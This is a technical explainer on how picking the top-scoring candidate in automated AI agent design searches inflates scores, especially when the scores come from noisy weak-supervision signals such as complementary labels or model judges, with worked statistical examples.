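# Selection bias when automated agent design optimizes against noisy oversight scores

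## What is automated agent design, and why does picking the top score mislead?

Automated agent design is a family of methods in which software, usually built on a language model, writes and tests AI agents in place of a human engineer. *Inefficiencies of Meta Agents for Agent Design* (El, Yuksekgonul and Zou, 2025) uses "agent" to mean a computer program that receives a question and calls a language model to answer it. A simple agent might ask the model once and return its reply. A more elaborate one might collect five replies, have the model criticise each, and take a vote. Both can run on the same model and still differ a good deal in accuracy, so it is worth searching for better programs.

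A search of this kind produces many candidates and scores each one on a limited set of tasks. People then use the candidate with the highest score (the winner). If the tasks have an answer key, the score is the number of right answers. Otherwise it is an oversight score, an estimate based on weaker judgements by people or other models. Both kinds of score are noisy, so the winner among many candidates probably owes part of its lead to luck.

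Search methods differ in how much of the agent they can change. *ADIAS* (2026) sorts them into three levels: those that rewrite only the prompts, those that rearrange the agent's structure within a predefined set of parts, and those that rewrite the whole program. Recent work tends to rewrite whole programs. In Meta-Harness, a 2026 system described in *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), the designing model can read stored files of the source code, execution traces and scores of every earlier candidate before it writes the next one. The survey *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) counts such searches among self-improving AI systems, the most ambitious of which use the current agent to rewrite its own code.

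### One search loop, step by step

*Automated Design of Agentic Systems* (Hu, Lu and Clune, 2024) described the research area and proposed Meta Agent Search, one of its first algorithms that work on whole programs. A "meta agent" (GPT-4 in the paper's experiments) writes candidate agents, which call a cheaper model (GPT-3.5).

1. The researchers start an archive with known hand-written agents, for instance one that tells the model to reason step by step before it answers.
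2. The meta agent reads the archive, describes an idea for a new agent and writes it as Python code. It then goes over its draft twice, looking for mistakes and checking that the design is new.
3. The software runs the new agent on a set of questions with known answers and records the score. If the code crashes, the meta agent gets up to five attempts at a repair.
4. The new agent enters the archive together with its score, and the loop goes back to step 2. Hu and colleagues ran 25 rounds on a set of visual puzzles called ARC and 30 rounds on each of four other benchmarks.

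The algorithm returns the whole archive, but someone using the result wants only one agent. El and colleagues observe that searches like this typically commit to the single top-scoring design.

AFlow (Zhang, Xiang and colleagues, 2024) arranges its candidate workflows as a tree. In each round, it picks an earlier workflow, favouring high scorers, has a language model edit it, and runs the edited version five times to get a steadier score. It returns the single best workflow it has found.

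The questions in step 3 make up the selection set, the tasks whose scores determine which candidate survives. Papers often call it the validation set. A held-out set contains tasks that nobody uses to choose or guide candidates, so it can provide an independent check at the end. Selection sets tend to be small, partly to save money. Hu and colleagues used 20 questions for the ARC puzzles, 32 for a graduate-level science test and 128 for each of the other three benchmarks, with held-out sets of 60, 166 and 800 respectively. A full run cost them roughly $300 to $500 in model fees, most of it for running the candidates, and every extra selection question makes each candidate more expensive to test.

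A held-out set is no longer held out once someone uses it to choose between agents. On ARC, Hu and colleagues evaluated all the discovered agents on the 60 held-out questions, then took the three with the highest accuracy for a later experiment on other language models. Those three had scored 12.7% to 13.7% with GPT-3.5, compared with 8.0% for the best hand-written agent. Choosing them this way made the 60 questions a selection set, so some of their lead is probably luck.

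### What an unbiased score promises

An agent's true quality is the share of all questions of a certain kind that it would answer correctly. Its score on a random sample of those questions will differ from its true quality by chance. The typical size of this error, called the standard error, is the square root of p(1 − p)/n, where p is the true quality and n is the number of questions. For an agent with a true quality of 50%, the standard error is about 11 percentage points on 20 questions, 4.4 points on 128 and 1.8 points on 800. Running the same agent several times on the same questions, as Hu and colleagues did on ARC, averages out the randomness in the model's replies but not the error from which 20 questions happened to be drawn.

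An unbiased score is one whose errors average out to zero. If we choose one agent in advance and score it on many fresh random draws of questions, those scores will average out to its true quality. Not every selection set gives unbiased scores. Zhang and colleagues, for example, set aside a fifth of each dataset for validation, ran a blank template on it five times, and kept only the problems on which scores varied a lot. That may be a sensible way to save money, but a score on those problems estimates accuracy on that kind of problem, not on the whole dataset.

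Even a perfectly random selection set carries the condition "fix one agent in advance". Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, state it for the comparison between a candidate and the agent it would replace: the measured difference is unbiased on a fresh set of tasks. The winner of a search does not meet the condition, because nobody knows which candidate it will be until the scores are in. (A search that reads earlier scores before it proposes the next candidate strains the condition further.)

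### Three options worth nothing

The decision analysts James Smith and Robert Winkler introduced this problem in 2006 as the optimizer's curse. Their simplest example, reproduced in Ben-Haim's *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse* (2019), has three options whose true values are all zero. An analyst measures each option with an independent, normally distributed error that has a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 1, so each measurement is unbiased. The analyst then picks the option with the highest measurement. That measurement averages 0.85, so the analyst expects to gain 0.85 on average but gains nothing.

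When three options are equally good, the highest score overstates the true value by an average of 85% of a standard error, whatever the scale. If three agents are each right half the time, and each is scored on its own random draw of 128 questions, the best of the three scores will average a little under 54%. The overstatement grows with more options, but more and more slowly. It averages 1.03 standard errors for four equal options and 1.54 for ten.

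Picking the highest score introduces bias even when no single measurement is biased, as an even smaller example from Smith and Winkler shows. Two options have the same true value, and each measurement is independently too high or too low by a fixed amount, with equal probability. For either option alone, the errors average out to zero. But the higher of the two measurements is too low only when both are too low, which happens a quarter of the time. The other three quarters of the time, it is too high. Ranking first is therefore evidence that an option's score is too high.

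The general argument does not assume normal distributions or equal options. Call the truly best option B and the top scorer W.

- W's score is at least as high as B's score, because W came first.
- W's true value is at most B's true value, because B is the best.
- The amount by which W's score exceeds W's true value is therefore at least the corresponding amount for B.

The measurements don't affect which option is B, so B's error averages zero. W's error therefore averages at least zero, and more than zero if noise can put another option ahead of B.

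The bias shrinks when the options' errors are correlated or when their true values differ. If both measurements in the two-option case always err together, the bias disappears. Candidates in an agent search usually face the same questions, so they share part of their error, and that part cannot help one candidate overtake another. Smith and Winkler also simulated three options with true values evenly spaced around zero. *Correction to: "The Optimizer's Curse"* (Smith and Winkler, 2007) fixes a mistake in that simulation. With a spacing of one standard deviation, the average overstatement is 0.54, not the 0.22 in the original paper, and the analyst picks the truly best option 73% of the time. With a spacing of three, the overstatement falls to 0.07 and the choice is right 98% of the time. The mistake did not affect the original figure of 0.85 for three equal options.

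### Inflation, overstatement and selection loss

"The winner's score misleads" can mean several different things, and an invented example helps separate them. In the example, a search begins with a starting agent and proposes two rewrites. The last column holds values that nobody running a search can see directly and that a held-out score can only estimate.

| Agent | Score on the selection set | True quality |
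|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 58% | 60% |
| Rewrite A | 70% | 63% |
| Rewrite B | 64% | 65% |

Rewrite A wins. Its inflation is its score on the selection set minus its true quality: 70 − 63, or 7 points.

The overstatement of a gain is the measured improvement over the starting agent minus the true improvement. On the selection set, the search appears to gain 12 points (70 − 58). The true gain is 3 points (63 − 60), so the search log overstates it by 9. Hu and Tang define the same quantity as the inflation of the final program minus the inflation of the starting one, which here is 7 − (−2). The starting agent scored 2 points below its true score by chance, which adds 2 points to the apparent gain.

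Selection loss is the difference in true performance between the best agent and the one the search picked. Rewrite B was truly the best at 65%, but the search returned an agent at 63%, so the loss is 2 points.

If rewrite B's true quality were 63% instead of 65% and everything else stayed the same, the selection loss would be zero, because no available agent would be better than the one the search returned. The inflation would still be 7 points and the overstated gain still 9. Similarly, in Smith and Winkler's example of three worthless options, the winning score is too high by 0.85 on average, yet no other choice would have been better. A badly inflated score therefore doesn't prove that the choice was bad. The inflation may not matter to someone who only wants the best agent on the list, but it does matter to someone who has to decide whether the agent is good enough to deploy or whether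 the search was worth its cost.

Inflation and overstatement also diverge when the selection questions happen to be easy. If all three scores in the table were 5 points higher, the winner's inflation would rise from 7 to 12, but the overstatement of the gain would stay at 9, because the starting agent had the same easy questions. El and colleagues report selection and held-out scores for the top agents of their searches, averaged over three runs. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam across many subjects, the selection score was 8 to 11 points above the held-out score under each of three search strategies. On DROP, a reading comprehension test, the two scores never differed by much more than a point. Selection on noise probably explains some of the gap on MMLU, but the selection questions may also have been easier by chance, which would have raised every agent's score alike. We can't tell from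 the gap alone how much each contributed.

The usual name for this problem, the "winner's curse", can refer to several different quantities. The term comes from auctions. In *Goodness estimate biaser*, Yudkowsky compares the optimizer's curse with the auction version, in which several bidders make unbiased but noisy guesses at an item's worth and the winner is likely to be one who guessed too high. For experiments that pick the best of several treatments, Berman, Zhang and Zhao (2026), in *Valuing Winners*, found three definitions in use. The first is the winner's score minus its own true value, which is inflation as defined above. The second is the winner's score minus the true value of the best option, whether or not that option won. The third is regret, the same thing as selection loss, and it equals the first minus the second. In the table these are 7, 5 and 2 points, so two careful authors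 could report a winner's curse of 7 points or of 5 for the same search.

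## How noisy is an unbiased score built from weak supervision?

If a task has an answer key, 100 questions are enough to measure an agent's accuracy with a standard error of at most 5 percentage points. For many tasks, nobody can write an answer key. An oversight score for such a task can still be unbiased, but it may be so noisy that it barely separates a good candidate from a mediocre one. Yin, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025) built an unbiased score from very weak human judgements and ran two agent searches on it. Their paper, *Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision*, shows how large the noise can get.

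### Experts who can only say "not this one"

Experts in difficult fields tend to have narrow specialties. A cardiologist can often say with confidence that a puzzling disease is not cardiovascular without knowing what it is. An engineer responsible for one component of a large service can confirm that a bug doesn't come from that component. A judgement that one particular option is wrong is called a complementary label, whereas an ordinary label identifies the right option.

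Yin and colleagues propose collecting labels from specialists. Each question has K options, each in a different specialist's field. For every question, the organisers pick one of the K specialists at random and ask whether that specialist's option is correct. A "yes" gives an ordinary label and a "no" gives a complementary label. Because the pick is random, a rejected option is equally likely to be any of the K − 1 wrong ones. The score depends on this uniformity, which would fail if, for example, people could choose to reject the most tempting wrong answer.

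The experiments used benchmarks that already had answer keys, and a program, rather than specialists, picked wrong options at random. They therefore test the statistics but not how reliably real specialists would identify wrong options.

### From rejected options to an accuracy

Suppose an agent answers correctly with probability A. A correct answer never coincides with the rejected option, because the rejected option is wrong. An incorrect answer is one of the K − 1 wrong options, so it coincides with the rejected one with probability 1/(K − 1). Let q be the share of answers that avoid the rejected option. On average,

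q = A + (1 − A)(K − 2)/(K − 1) = (A + K − 2)/(K − 1).

Solving for A gives the estimator:

accuracy = (K − 1)q − (K − 2).

With four options this is 3q − 2. An agent that guesses at random avoids the rejected option three quarters of the time, so the formula gives 3 × 0.75 − 2 = 0.25, which is the agent's accuracy.

One of the benchmarks is GPQA, a graduate-level science test with four options per question. The searches found agents that answered about 45% of its questions correctly, and an agent with that accuracy avoids the rejected option on about 82% of questions. The selection set had 88 questions. An agent that avoids the rejected option on 72 of them gets a score of 45.5%, and one that avoids it on 71 gets 42.0%. A single question therefore moves the score by 3.4 points, compared with 1.1 points under full labels. The score can also be negative. An agent that avoids the rejected option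 on 58 questions gets −2.3%. Rounding negative scores up to zero would make the estimator biased.

### How large the error is

The share q is a plain proportion, so its variance is q(1 − q)/n for n labels. Multiplying q by K − 1 multiplies the variance by (K − 1)². After substituting for q, the variance of the corrected score is

(A + K − 2)(1 − A)/n,

compared with A(1 − A)/n for full labels. For GPQA, with A = 0.45 and one rejected option for each of the 88 items, the standard error is 12.4 points. Full labels would give 5.3 points. An agent whose true accuracy is 45% would score below 33% or above 57% about a third of the time. (The paper does not specify how many rejected options each item carried in the searches, so the figure of 12.4 rests on the assumption of one.)

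Dividing one variance by the other gives the number of complementary labels needed to match one full label, 1 + (K − 2)/A. For the GPQA case this is 5.4, so it takes 479 complementary labels to match 88 full ones. The factor grows with the number of options and falls with accuracy. Yin and colleagues also tried EDINET-Bench, where the task is to sort Japanese financial reports into 16 industries. The model was right about 20% of the time, which makes the factor about 71.

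The paper also proves an error bound for small samples that holds regardless of the agent's accuracy. This bound is much looser than the usual normal approximation. For 88 four-option items, it puts the error below 43 points with at least 95% probability, while the approximation gives about 24 points.

On standard benchmarks, the scores were consistent with the algebra. With 300 labels of each kind on MMLU-Pro, which has ten options per question, the estimated standard error was 8.0 points for complementary labels and 2.4 for ordinary ones. Averaged over three runs, the complementary score was 77.0%, against 78.0% for the full answer key. On GPQA, with 120 labels, the same averages were 59.2% and 59.5%. Three runs are too few to test for a small bias, but the proof that the score is unbiased does not depend on them.

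### Mixing the two kinds of label

Real specialists would sometimes say yes, which gives an ordinary label instead of a complementary one. If the organisers ask one random specialist about each of 88 four-option items, they can expect about 22 ordinary labels and 66 complementary ones. For an agent with 45% accuracy, the standard error is 10.6 percentage points using only the ordinary labels and 14.3 using only the complementary labels.

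Yin and colleagues combine the two estimates in a weighted average, giving more weight to the one with the smaller variance. The best weight on the ordinary estimate is the variance of the complementary estimate divided by the sum of the two variances. Here that weight is about 0.65, and the combined standard error is 8.5 points.

The best weight depends on the unknown accuracy, which in practice has to be estimated. If the estimate comes from the same labels, the mixture is no longer exactly unbiased, although the bias vanishes as the sample grows. Estimating the accuracy on a separate pilot set avoids this bias. With very small samples, the weight can be badly wrong. For example, if the agent happens to get all its ordinary items right, their estimated variance is zero and the complementary labels get no weight.

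A second method, maximum likelihood, estimates accuracy as the value that makes two observed counts jointly most probable: right answers on items with ordinary labels and avoided options on items with complementary labels. This estimate is the root of a quadratic equation and, with many labels, is nearly the same as the weighted average. On GPQA, both methods had a standard error of 3.3 points with 120 ordinary and 360 complementary labels, compared with 4.4 points for the ordinary labels alone. The gain is useful but modest for 360 extra labels.

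### Noise from items, labels and repeated runs

The variance of the complementary score splits into two parts:

(A + K − 2)(1 − A) = A(1 − A) + (K − 2)(1 − A).

The A(1 − A) term comes from the sampling of items and from randomness in the agent's replies, so it would remain even with a perfect answer key. The (K − 2)(1 − A) term comes from which wrong option was put to a specialist. In the GPQA case these terms are 0.25 and 1.10 per item, so randomness in the labels accounts for 82% of the variance.

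All of the label noise comes from wrong answers. With four options, a wrong answer adds +1 to the total two times in three and −2 one time in three. These contributions average to zero, the correct value for a wrong answer, but each one is off by 1 or 2.

More specialists looking at the same item would reduce this noise. The table gives standard errors for an agent at 45% on four-option questions.

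| Labelling | Number of labels | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| 88 items, one rejected option each | 88 | 12.4 points |
| 88 items, two different rejected options each | 176 | 7.7 points |
| 88 items, three different rejected options each | 264 | 5.3 points |
| 264 items, one rejected option each | 264 | 7.1 points |
| 479 items, one rejected option each | 479 | 5.3 points |
| 88 items, full labels | 88 | 5.3 points |

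Rejecting three of four options leaves only one, so three rejections amount to a full label. With 264 rejections available, it is better to fully label 88 items than to collect one rejection on each of 264. Evaluation on the smaller set also takes less work to run, because each candidate answers fewer questions.

Repeated runs help more when the agent's replies are more random. On GPQA, Hu and colleagues ran each candidate five times on their 32 selection questions. For an agent that is right 35% of the time, a single run has a standard error of 8.4 points. If the agent gives the same answers every time, five runs leave the error at 8.4. If five runs were as informative as 160 different questions, the error would fall to 3.8. The actual error is somewhere in between, and would be 6.5 points if half the variance came from differences in question difficulty. Repeated runs don't reliably remove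 label noise either, because an agent that keeps choosing the same wrong option will match the rejected option on every run or on none.

Agents scored on the same items and labels share part of their error, but complementary labels also add noise to the differences between their scores. An item that two agents both get wrong doesn't affect the difference under a full answer key, but under complementary labels it adds noise whenever the agents chose different wrong options and the specialist rejected one of them. Suppose two agents are each right 45% of the time, exactly one of them is right on 20% of items, and they give different wrong answers on another 10%. On 88 items, the standard error of the difference between their scores is 4.8 points with a full answer key and 11.7 points with one complementary label per item. A search that compares such agents will often rank them by luck, which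 inflates the winner's score.

### Two agent searches on complementary labels

Yin and colleagues used this score in two existing searches, AFlow and Meta Agent Search, which they call ADAS after the title of the paper that introduced it. Besides GPQA, they tested on Math-MC, a set of mathematics problems with five answer options, and Medical Abstracts, which involves sorting paper abstracts by disease category. GPQA had 88 selection items and 458 held-out items, and the other two each had 120 and 800. AFlow ran every candidate three times.

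Each search had two versions. One used the raw share q as its score and the other used the corrected accuracy. These are the held-out accuracies of the agents they returned:

| Benchmark | ADAS, raw | ADAS, corrected | AFlow, raw | AFlow, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA | 47.2% | 42.4% | 47.2% | 47.2% |
| Math-MC | 88.1% | 84.2% | 86.5% | 86.8% |
| Medical Abstracts | 61.6% | 67.8% | 68.5% | 68.9% |

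The researchers' main comparison used the better version of each search, and both searches beat seven hand-designed agents on all three benchmarks. "Better" presumably refers to held-out accuracy, since the raw score on the selection set is never lower than the corrected one. If so, the held-out items helped choose between two agents, which probably inflated the reported accuracy only slightly. If both agents are equally good and their errors are independent, the better of the two scores is too high by 0.56 standard errors on average, or 1.3 points on GPQA. Still, the ADAS result on GPQA would have been 42.4% instead of 47.2% if the researchers had committed to the corrected score in advance.

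A bigger limitation is that no search on full labels is reported, so we can't tell how much the label noise worsened the results. Beating hand-designed agents may not require precise scores. A capable language model that writes a few dozen agent designs will probably produce some good ones, and even a crude score can filter out the failures.

The searches may also have used more information than the score. In AFlow as Zhang and colleagues describe it, the model that edits a workflow receives logs showing the workflow's predictions next to the expected outputs. Yin and colleagues list their changes to AFlow's prompt and answer extraction but do not mention removing the expected outputs. If the expected outputs stayed in the logs, the editing model had access to the right answers even though the score did not use them.

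Yin and colleagues also cite the winning agents' designs as evidence that weak labels can shape how an agent works. On Medical Abstracts, AFlow's winning agent writes a review of the abstract, generates several candidate answers, then picks the most consistent one. But AFlow starts with ready-made parts that include "review" and "ensemble" steps, so it might well have built this pipeline with any usable score.

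### Does the correction make the search worse?

The two versions of ADAS differ by 4 to 6 points on every benchmark. Yin and colleagues attribute this gap to "variance amplification". The correction multiplies the variance by (K − 1)², which is nine for four options. They argue that the extra noise is harmful when the signal is weak, as on GPQA.

That explanation can't be right as it stands. The corrected score, 3q − 2, increases linearly with q, so if we score a fixed pool of candidates on the same items with the same labels, the correction doesn't change their ranking. It triples the noise, but it also triples the gaps between candidates (raw scores of 82% and 80% become 46% and 40%), so the candidates are exactly as hard to tell apart as before.

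The correction can still matter if the search responds to the size of the scores as well as their order. AFlow does. It picks the next workflow to edit from the top three plus the initial one, a rule that *Rethinking the Value of Multi-Agent Workflow* (2026) also adopts. Workflow i, with score s_i, has probability

λ/n + (1 − λ) × exp(α(s_i − s_max)) / Σ exp(α(s_j − s_max)),

where n is the number of workflows to choose from, s_max is the highest score, λ = 0.2 and α = 0.4. The λ term spreads some probability evenly, and the exponential term favours high scorers, more strongly as the gaps widen.

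Suppose the four workflows have raw scores of 84%, 82%, 80% and 78%. If the formula takes percentages, the correction raises the leader's chance of selection from 51% to 78%, so AFlow would concentrate much more on its current leader. (The paper's pseudocode swaps the values of λ and α, which changes these figures to 35% and 52%.) If the formula takes fractions such as 0.84, the leader's chance rises only from 25.2% to 25.7%. Zhang and colleagues do not state which unit they use. In any case, there is very little to explain, because AFlow's held-out results differ by at most 0.4 points between versions.

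The large differences are in ADAS, whose meta agent reads the scores in the archive and has instructions to maximise them. An agent with 45% accuracy has an archive score of roughly 82% in one version and 45% in the other. A language model might well refine a design that seems to score 82% and abandon one that scores 45%. The correction could plausibly change the search in this way, but the experiments don't test it.

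The other possible explanation is chance. The two agents' held-out scores differ by 4.8 points on GPQA, 3.9 on Math-MC and 6.2 on Medical Abstracts. If we treat the agents' errors as independent, the standard errors of these differences are about 3.3, 1.7 and 2.4 points, so the differences are 1.5, 2.3 and 2.6 standard errors. The GPQA difference could easily be noise in the held-out set. On the other two benchmarks, ADAS probably returned agents of different quality.

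But two runs of the same search with the same score could also return agents of different quality, because the meta agent writes different candidates each time. The paper reports one accuracy for each combination, with no repeated runs to measure this variation. The results also don't fit the amplification explanation. The correction should hurt most where agents are least accurate, yet ADAS lost almost as much accuracy on Math-MC, the easiest benchmark, as on GPQA, the hardest, and it gained on Medical Abstracts, which lies between them. Until someone repeats the searches, chance variation between runs seems the most likely explanation.

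### Model judges with a few expert labels

Many oversight scores come from a language model acting as a judge. It can rate thousands of answers at low cost, so the chance error can be tiny, but its ratings may be consistently wrong in one direction. Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, used the answers of Llama 3 70B, which gets 79% of MMLU right, as the answer key for ten leading models. The resulting ranking was badly out of order, because better models lose credit for correct answers wherever the judge is wrong. In an extreme case with two options per question, where every candidate is right whenever the judge is right, the judge ranks the candidates in exactly the reverse of their true order.

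A judge can agree closely with experts and still be biased. If it agrees with the truth on a share r of answers, its bias can be up to 1 − r in either direction. Without further assumptions, 95% agreement guarantees the correct order only for candidates more than 10 points apart.

A few expert ratings can remove the bias. Angelopoulos, Eisenstein and colleagues (2025), in *Cost-Optimal Active AI Model Evaluation*, study an estimator that works in three steps:

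1. The judge rates every answer.
2. An expert also rates each answer with some probability p.
3. For every answer the expert rated, the evaluator takes the expert's rating minus the judge's, divides it by p and adds it to the judge's rating. The average over all answers is the score.

Dividing the expert's corrections by p accounts for the answers the expert never saw, so the score is an unbiased estimate of the average expert rating. Its variance over T answers is [V + D(1/p − 1)]/T, where V is the variance of the expert's ratings and D is the mean squared difference between judge and expert. For right-or-wrong ratings, D is the rate at which they disagree.

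If an agent is right 45% of the time, a judge rates 1,000 of its answers and disagrees with the expert on 15% of them, and the expert rates a random 10%, the estimate that combines both sets of ratings has a standard error of 4.0 points. The roughly 100 expert ratings alone would give 5.0, and it would take about 155 of them to match the combined estimate, so the 1,000 judge ratings are worth about 55 expert ratings. If an expert rating costs 100 times as much as a judge rating, this estimator stops being worthwhile once the judge disagrees with the expert on about a quarter of the answers. Angelopoulos and colleagues also derive a version that sends the expert more of the answers the judge is likely to get wrong, which helps when some items are much harder to judge than others.

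Better estimators can't improve on this by much. Dorner and colleagues prove that if the judge is no more accurate at the task than the model it evaluates, no unbiased method can save more than half of the expert labels, however many judge ratings it uses. If the judge's ratings have correlation ρ with the true ones, unlimited judge ratings can at best multiply the variance by 1 − ρ², so halving the expert labels requires a correlation of about 0.71. In the example above, if the judge marks as many answers right as the expert does, ρ is 0.70. In their experiments on two benchmarks, savings beyond a factor of two appeared only when the strongest models judged much weaker ones. The limit of one half may well apply to agent search, since an agent that makes several calls to a model can be more accurate than the same model judging in a single call.

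Complementary labels avoid the limit because their bias is known in advance. Since specialists are assigned at random, the raw share q is too high by (K − 2)(1 − A)/(K − 1) on average, and algebra can remove this excess without any full labels. A judge's bias is unknown and can differ between candidates, so experts have to measure it. On multiple-choice questions, one expert answer per question is enough to score every candidate in the search. If the agents write free-form answers, experts have to rate a fresh sample for each candidate, so the expert work needed for unbiased scores grows with the length of the search.

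## How inflated is the winner's score, and how good is the winner?

If a search writes all its candidates before anyone scores them, the scores can't influence what it proposes. We can then work out how far the winner's score overstates its quality and how much better the winner really is than a typical candidate. Both depend on the number of candidates, how much they differ in quality and how noisy their scores are.

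### The highest of N random draws

If N equally good candidates have independent, normally distributed errors, the winner's error is the highest of N draws from a normal distribution. The highest draw falls below a given value only if all N draws do, so the probability of this is the probability for a single draw raised to the Nth power, as Ben-Haim works out. The average of the highest draw has no exact general formula, but numerical integration can give its value. *Calculating The Gaussian Expected Maximum* lists the values up to N = 200. For larger pools, *Accurate approximation of the expected value, standard deviation, and probability density function* gives the approximation (0.2069 ln ln N + 0.942)⁴.

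| Candidates (N) | Average of the highest draw, in standard errors | √(2 ln N) |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1.03 | 1.67 |
| 16 | 1.77 | 2.35 |
| 30 | 2.04 | 2.61 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 3.03 |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 3.72 |

The last column is a popular shortcut, but Hu and Tang warn that it is a good approximation only for large N. It is more useful as an upper limit, which *Representative Action Selection for Large Action Space Bandit Families* (2025) proves as follows. For any positive number δ, the exponential of δ times the highest error is at most the sum of the exponentials of δ times each error. For a normal error with standard deviation σ, each term averages exp(σ²δ²/2). Taking logarithms shows that the highest error averages at most (ln N)/δ + σ²δ/2. This bound is smallest when δ = √(2 ln N)/σ, where it equals σ√(2 ln N).

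This limit on average inflation holds even if the errors aren't independent. It also holds whatever the candidates' true qualities are, because the winner's error can't exceed the largest error in the pool. For 30 candidates and a standard error of 12.4 points, the limit is 32 points.

### Splitting the lead into quality and luck

Real candidates differ in quality. In a simple model, their true qualities follow a normal distribution with standard deviation s, and each score is the true quality plus an independent normal error with mean zero and standard deviation e. The scores then have a standard deviation of √(s² + e²). On average, the winner's score exceeds the pool average by this standard deviation times the constant from the table.

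To see how much of that lead is real, consider all the candidates that score some distance L above average. Some are good and some are lucky. In the normal model, their average true lead is a fixed fraction of L, equal to the covariance between quality and score divided by the variance of the scores. Errors are independent of quality, so the covariance is s² and the fraction is the reliability:

reliability = s²/(s² + e²).

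The same fraction applies to the winner, because the search picked it by its score alone. Therefore

real lead = reliability × measured lead,

inflation = (1 − reliability) × measured lead.

Hu and Tang derive this split for self-improvement loops and note that it is the breeder's equation from genetics. If a farmer breeds only the heaviest animals, their offspring exceed the herd average by just a fraction of the parents' lead, because part of that lead came from good feeding or luck.

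With perfect measurement, the winner's real lead would be s times the constant. Noisy scores reduce it to that amount multiplied by the square root of the reliability, and the difference is the selection loss.

### Thirty candidates, worked through

Suppose 30 candidates have true accuracies that average 45% with a standard deviation of 5 points, so about two thirds are between 40% and 50%. As calculated earlier, scores on 88 four-option questions have a standard error of 12.4 points with one complementary label per question and 5.3 points with full labels.

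With complementary labels, the scores have a standard deviation of √(5² + 12.4²) = 13.4 points and a reliability of 25/178.8 = 0.14. The winner's measured lead averages 2.04 × 13.4 = 27.3 points, of which 0.14 × 27.3 = 3.8 points are real. The winner's measured accuracy is therefore 72%, but its true accuracy is about 49%.

| Measurement | Reliability | Measured lead | Real lead | Inflation | Selection loss |
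|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complementary labels | 0.14 | 27.3 | 3.8 | 23.5 | 6.4 |
| Full labels | 0.47 | 14.9 | 7.0 | 7.9 | 3.2 |
| Perfect | 1 | 10.2 | 10.2 | 0 | 0 |

The noisiest scores produce the largest measured lead but the worst winner. With complementary labels, about eight of the other 29 candidates are truly better than the winner on average, compared with three or four with full labels.

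A larger true spread reduces inflation but, up to a point, increases selection loss. If all 30 candidates were equally good, inflation under complementary labels would rise to 25.3 points and the selection loss would be zero. If the spread were 10 points instead of 5, inflation would fall to 19.7 and the selection loss would rise to 7.6. The selection loss is greatest, at slightly more than 7.6 points, when the true spread is about four fifths of the standard error. At larger spreads it falls, because the best candidates stand out despite the noise.

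All these leads are relative to the pool average, which may be below the starting agent's quality. Suppose the average rewrite is 5 points worse than the agent it modifies. With complementary labels, the winner would be about 1 point worse than the starting agent, while the scores would show an average improvement of 22 points.

### Errors that candidates share

Candidates that answer the same questions share part of their error, whereas the analysis so far has treated their errors as independent. The shared part can't change their ranking, and complementary labels add to it, because when two candidates give the same wrong answer, the choice of rejected option affects both scores equally.

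The shared part of the error can be large. In the earlier example of two agents with 45% accuracy, the difference between their scores had a standard error of 11.7 points. If their errors had been independent, it would have been 17.5 points. Comparing the squares of these numbers shows that the agents shared about 55% of their error variance.

Suppose the 30 candidates share half of their error variance. Each candidate's own error is then 12.4/√2 = 8.8 points, and only this part enters the selection formula. The measured lead falls to 20.6 points and the reliability rises to 0.25. The real lead is therefore 5.1 points, the inflation is 15.6 and the selection loss is 5.2. With full labels, the same assumption gives a real lead of 8.2 points and an inflation of 4.6. Drawing a separate random sample of questions for each candidate would remove this benefit.

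The shared error still affects the winner's score. It averages zero over many searches, but in any one search it typically shifts all 30 scores in the same direction by about 8.8 points. This alone could easily make the inflation 7 points in one search and 24 in another.

Hu and Tang also found that about half the error variance was shared, but they measured each candidate's gain over the current agent. Every gain subtracts the same agent's score, which would make about half the error variance shared even if the candidates' own scores had independent errors. We therefore can't infer from their figure how much error the raw scores share.

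### Why a noisy score can still pick better agents

In the normal model, the real lead is positive whenever the candidates differ at all. If we pick two candidates at random, the higher scorer is truly better with probability

1/2 + arcsin(√reliability)/π.

This is 62% for complementary labels with independent errors, 67% if the candidates share half the error variance, and 74% for full labels with independent errors, compared with 50% for a coin toss.

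If all the scores are equally noisy, picking the candidate with the highest score is the best available choice. A candidate's expected quality rises with its score, so the top scorer has the highest expected quality even though its score is too high. Berman and colleagues came to a similar conclusion from simulated experiments. They recommend using the uncorrected scores to choose a treatment, but often a corrected estimate to predict how well it will perform.

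In *Even (very) noisy LLM evaluators are useful for improving AI agents*, a blog post from the software company TensorZero, Mishler tested how well noisy evaluators rank agents. He compared 25 agents on each of five tasks, with 50 recorded runs per agent. The agents differed in prompts and underlying models. A language model wrote the evaluators, and a program computed the true result of every run.

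On the word game Wordle, the evaluator's scores for single runs had a correlation of only 0.41 with the true results, but the agents' average scores had a correlation of 0.96 with their true averages. The evaluator ranked the better of two agents first in 87% of pairs on Wordle, and in 64% to 97% of pairs across all five tasks. The formula above fits these results fairly well if we replace the square root of the reliability with the correlation between averages. For Wordle it predicts 91%, compared with the observed 87%. For a task with a correlation of 0.43 it predicts 64%, which matches the observed figure.

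An agent search would probably do worse. Mishler computed the evaluator's averages and the true averages from the same 50 runs, so luck in which tasks an agent faced did not count as an error. His agents also used different models, so they probably differed more in quality than 30 rewrites of one program would. More runs also don't remove an evaluator's consistent bias, such as one towards a polished style.

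It is hard to tell how reliable the scores from a single search are. We can estimate s² by subtracting the error variance from the observed variance of the scores. With complementary labels and independent errors, the 30 scores should have a variance of about 179, and subtracting 154 leaves the correct answer, 25. But with only 30 scores, this variance has a standard error of about 47, so we could not distinguish a true spread of 5 points from no spread. With full labels, the estimate would be 25 give or take 14.

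### When some scores are noisier than others

Suppose 15 of the 30 candidates are scored with complementary labels and the other 15 with full labels, and the two groups are equally good on average. If errors are independent, the winner comes from the complementary-label group about 90% of the time, because its scores are noisier and large errors are much more common. The winner's real lead is about 3.8 points, no better than if all 30 candidates had complementary labels, so the more accurate scores help very little.

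The solution is to multiply each candidate's lead by its own reliability before comparing them. A lead of 25 points on complementary labels becomes 3.5, and a lead of 12 points on full labels becomes 5.6, so the second candidate is the better choice. Choosing this way raises the expected real lead to about 6 points.

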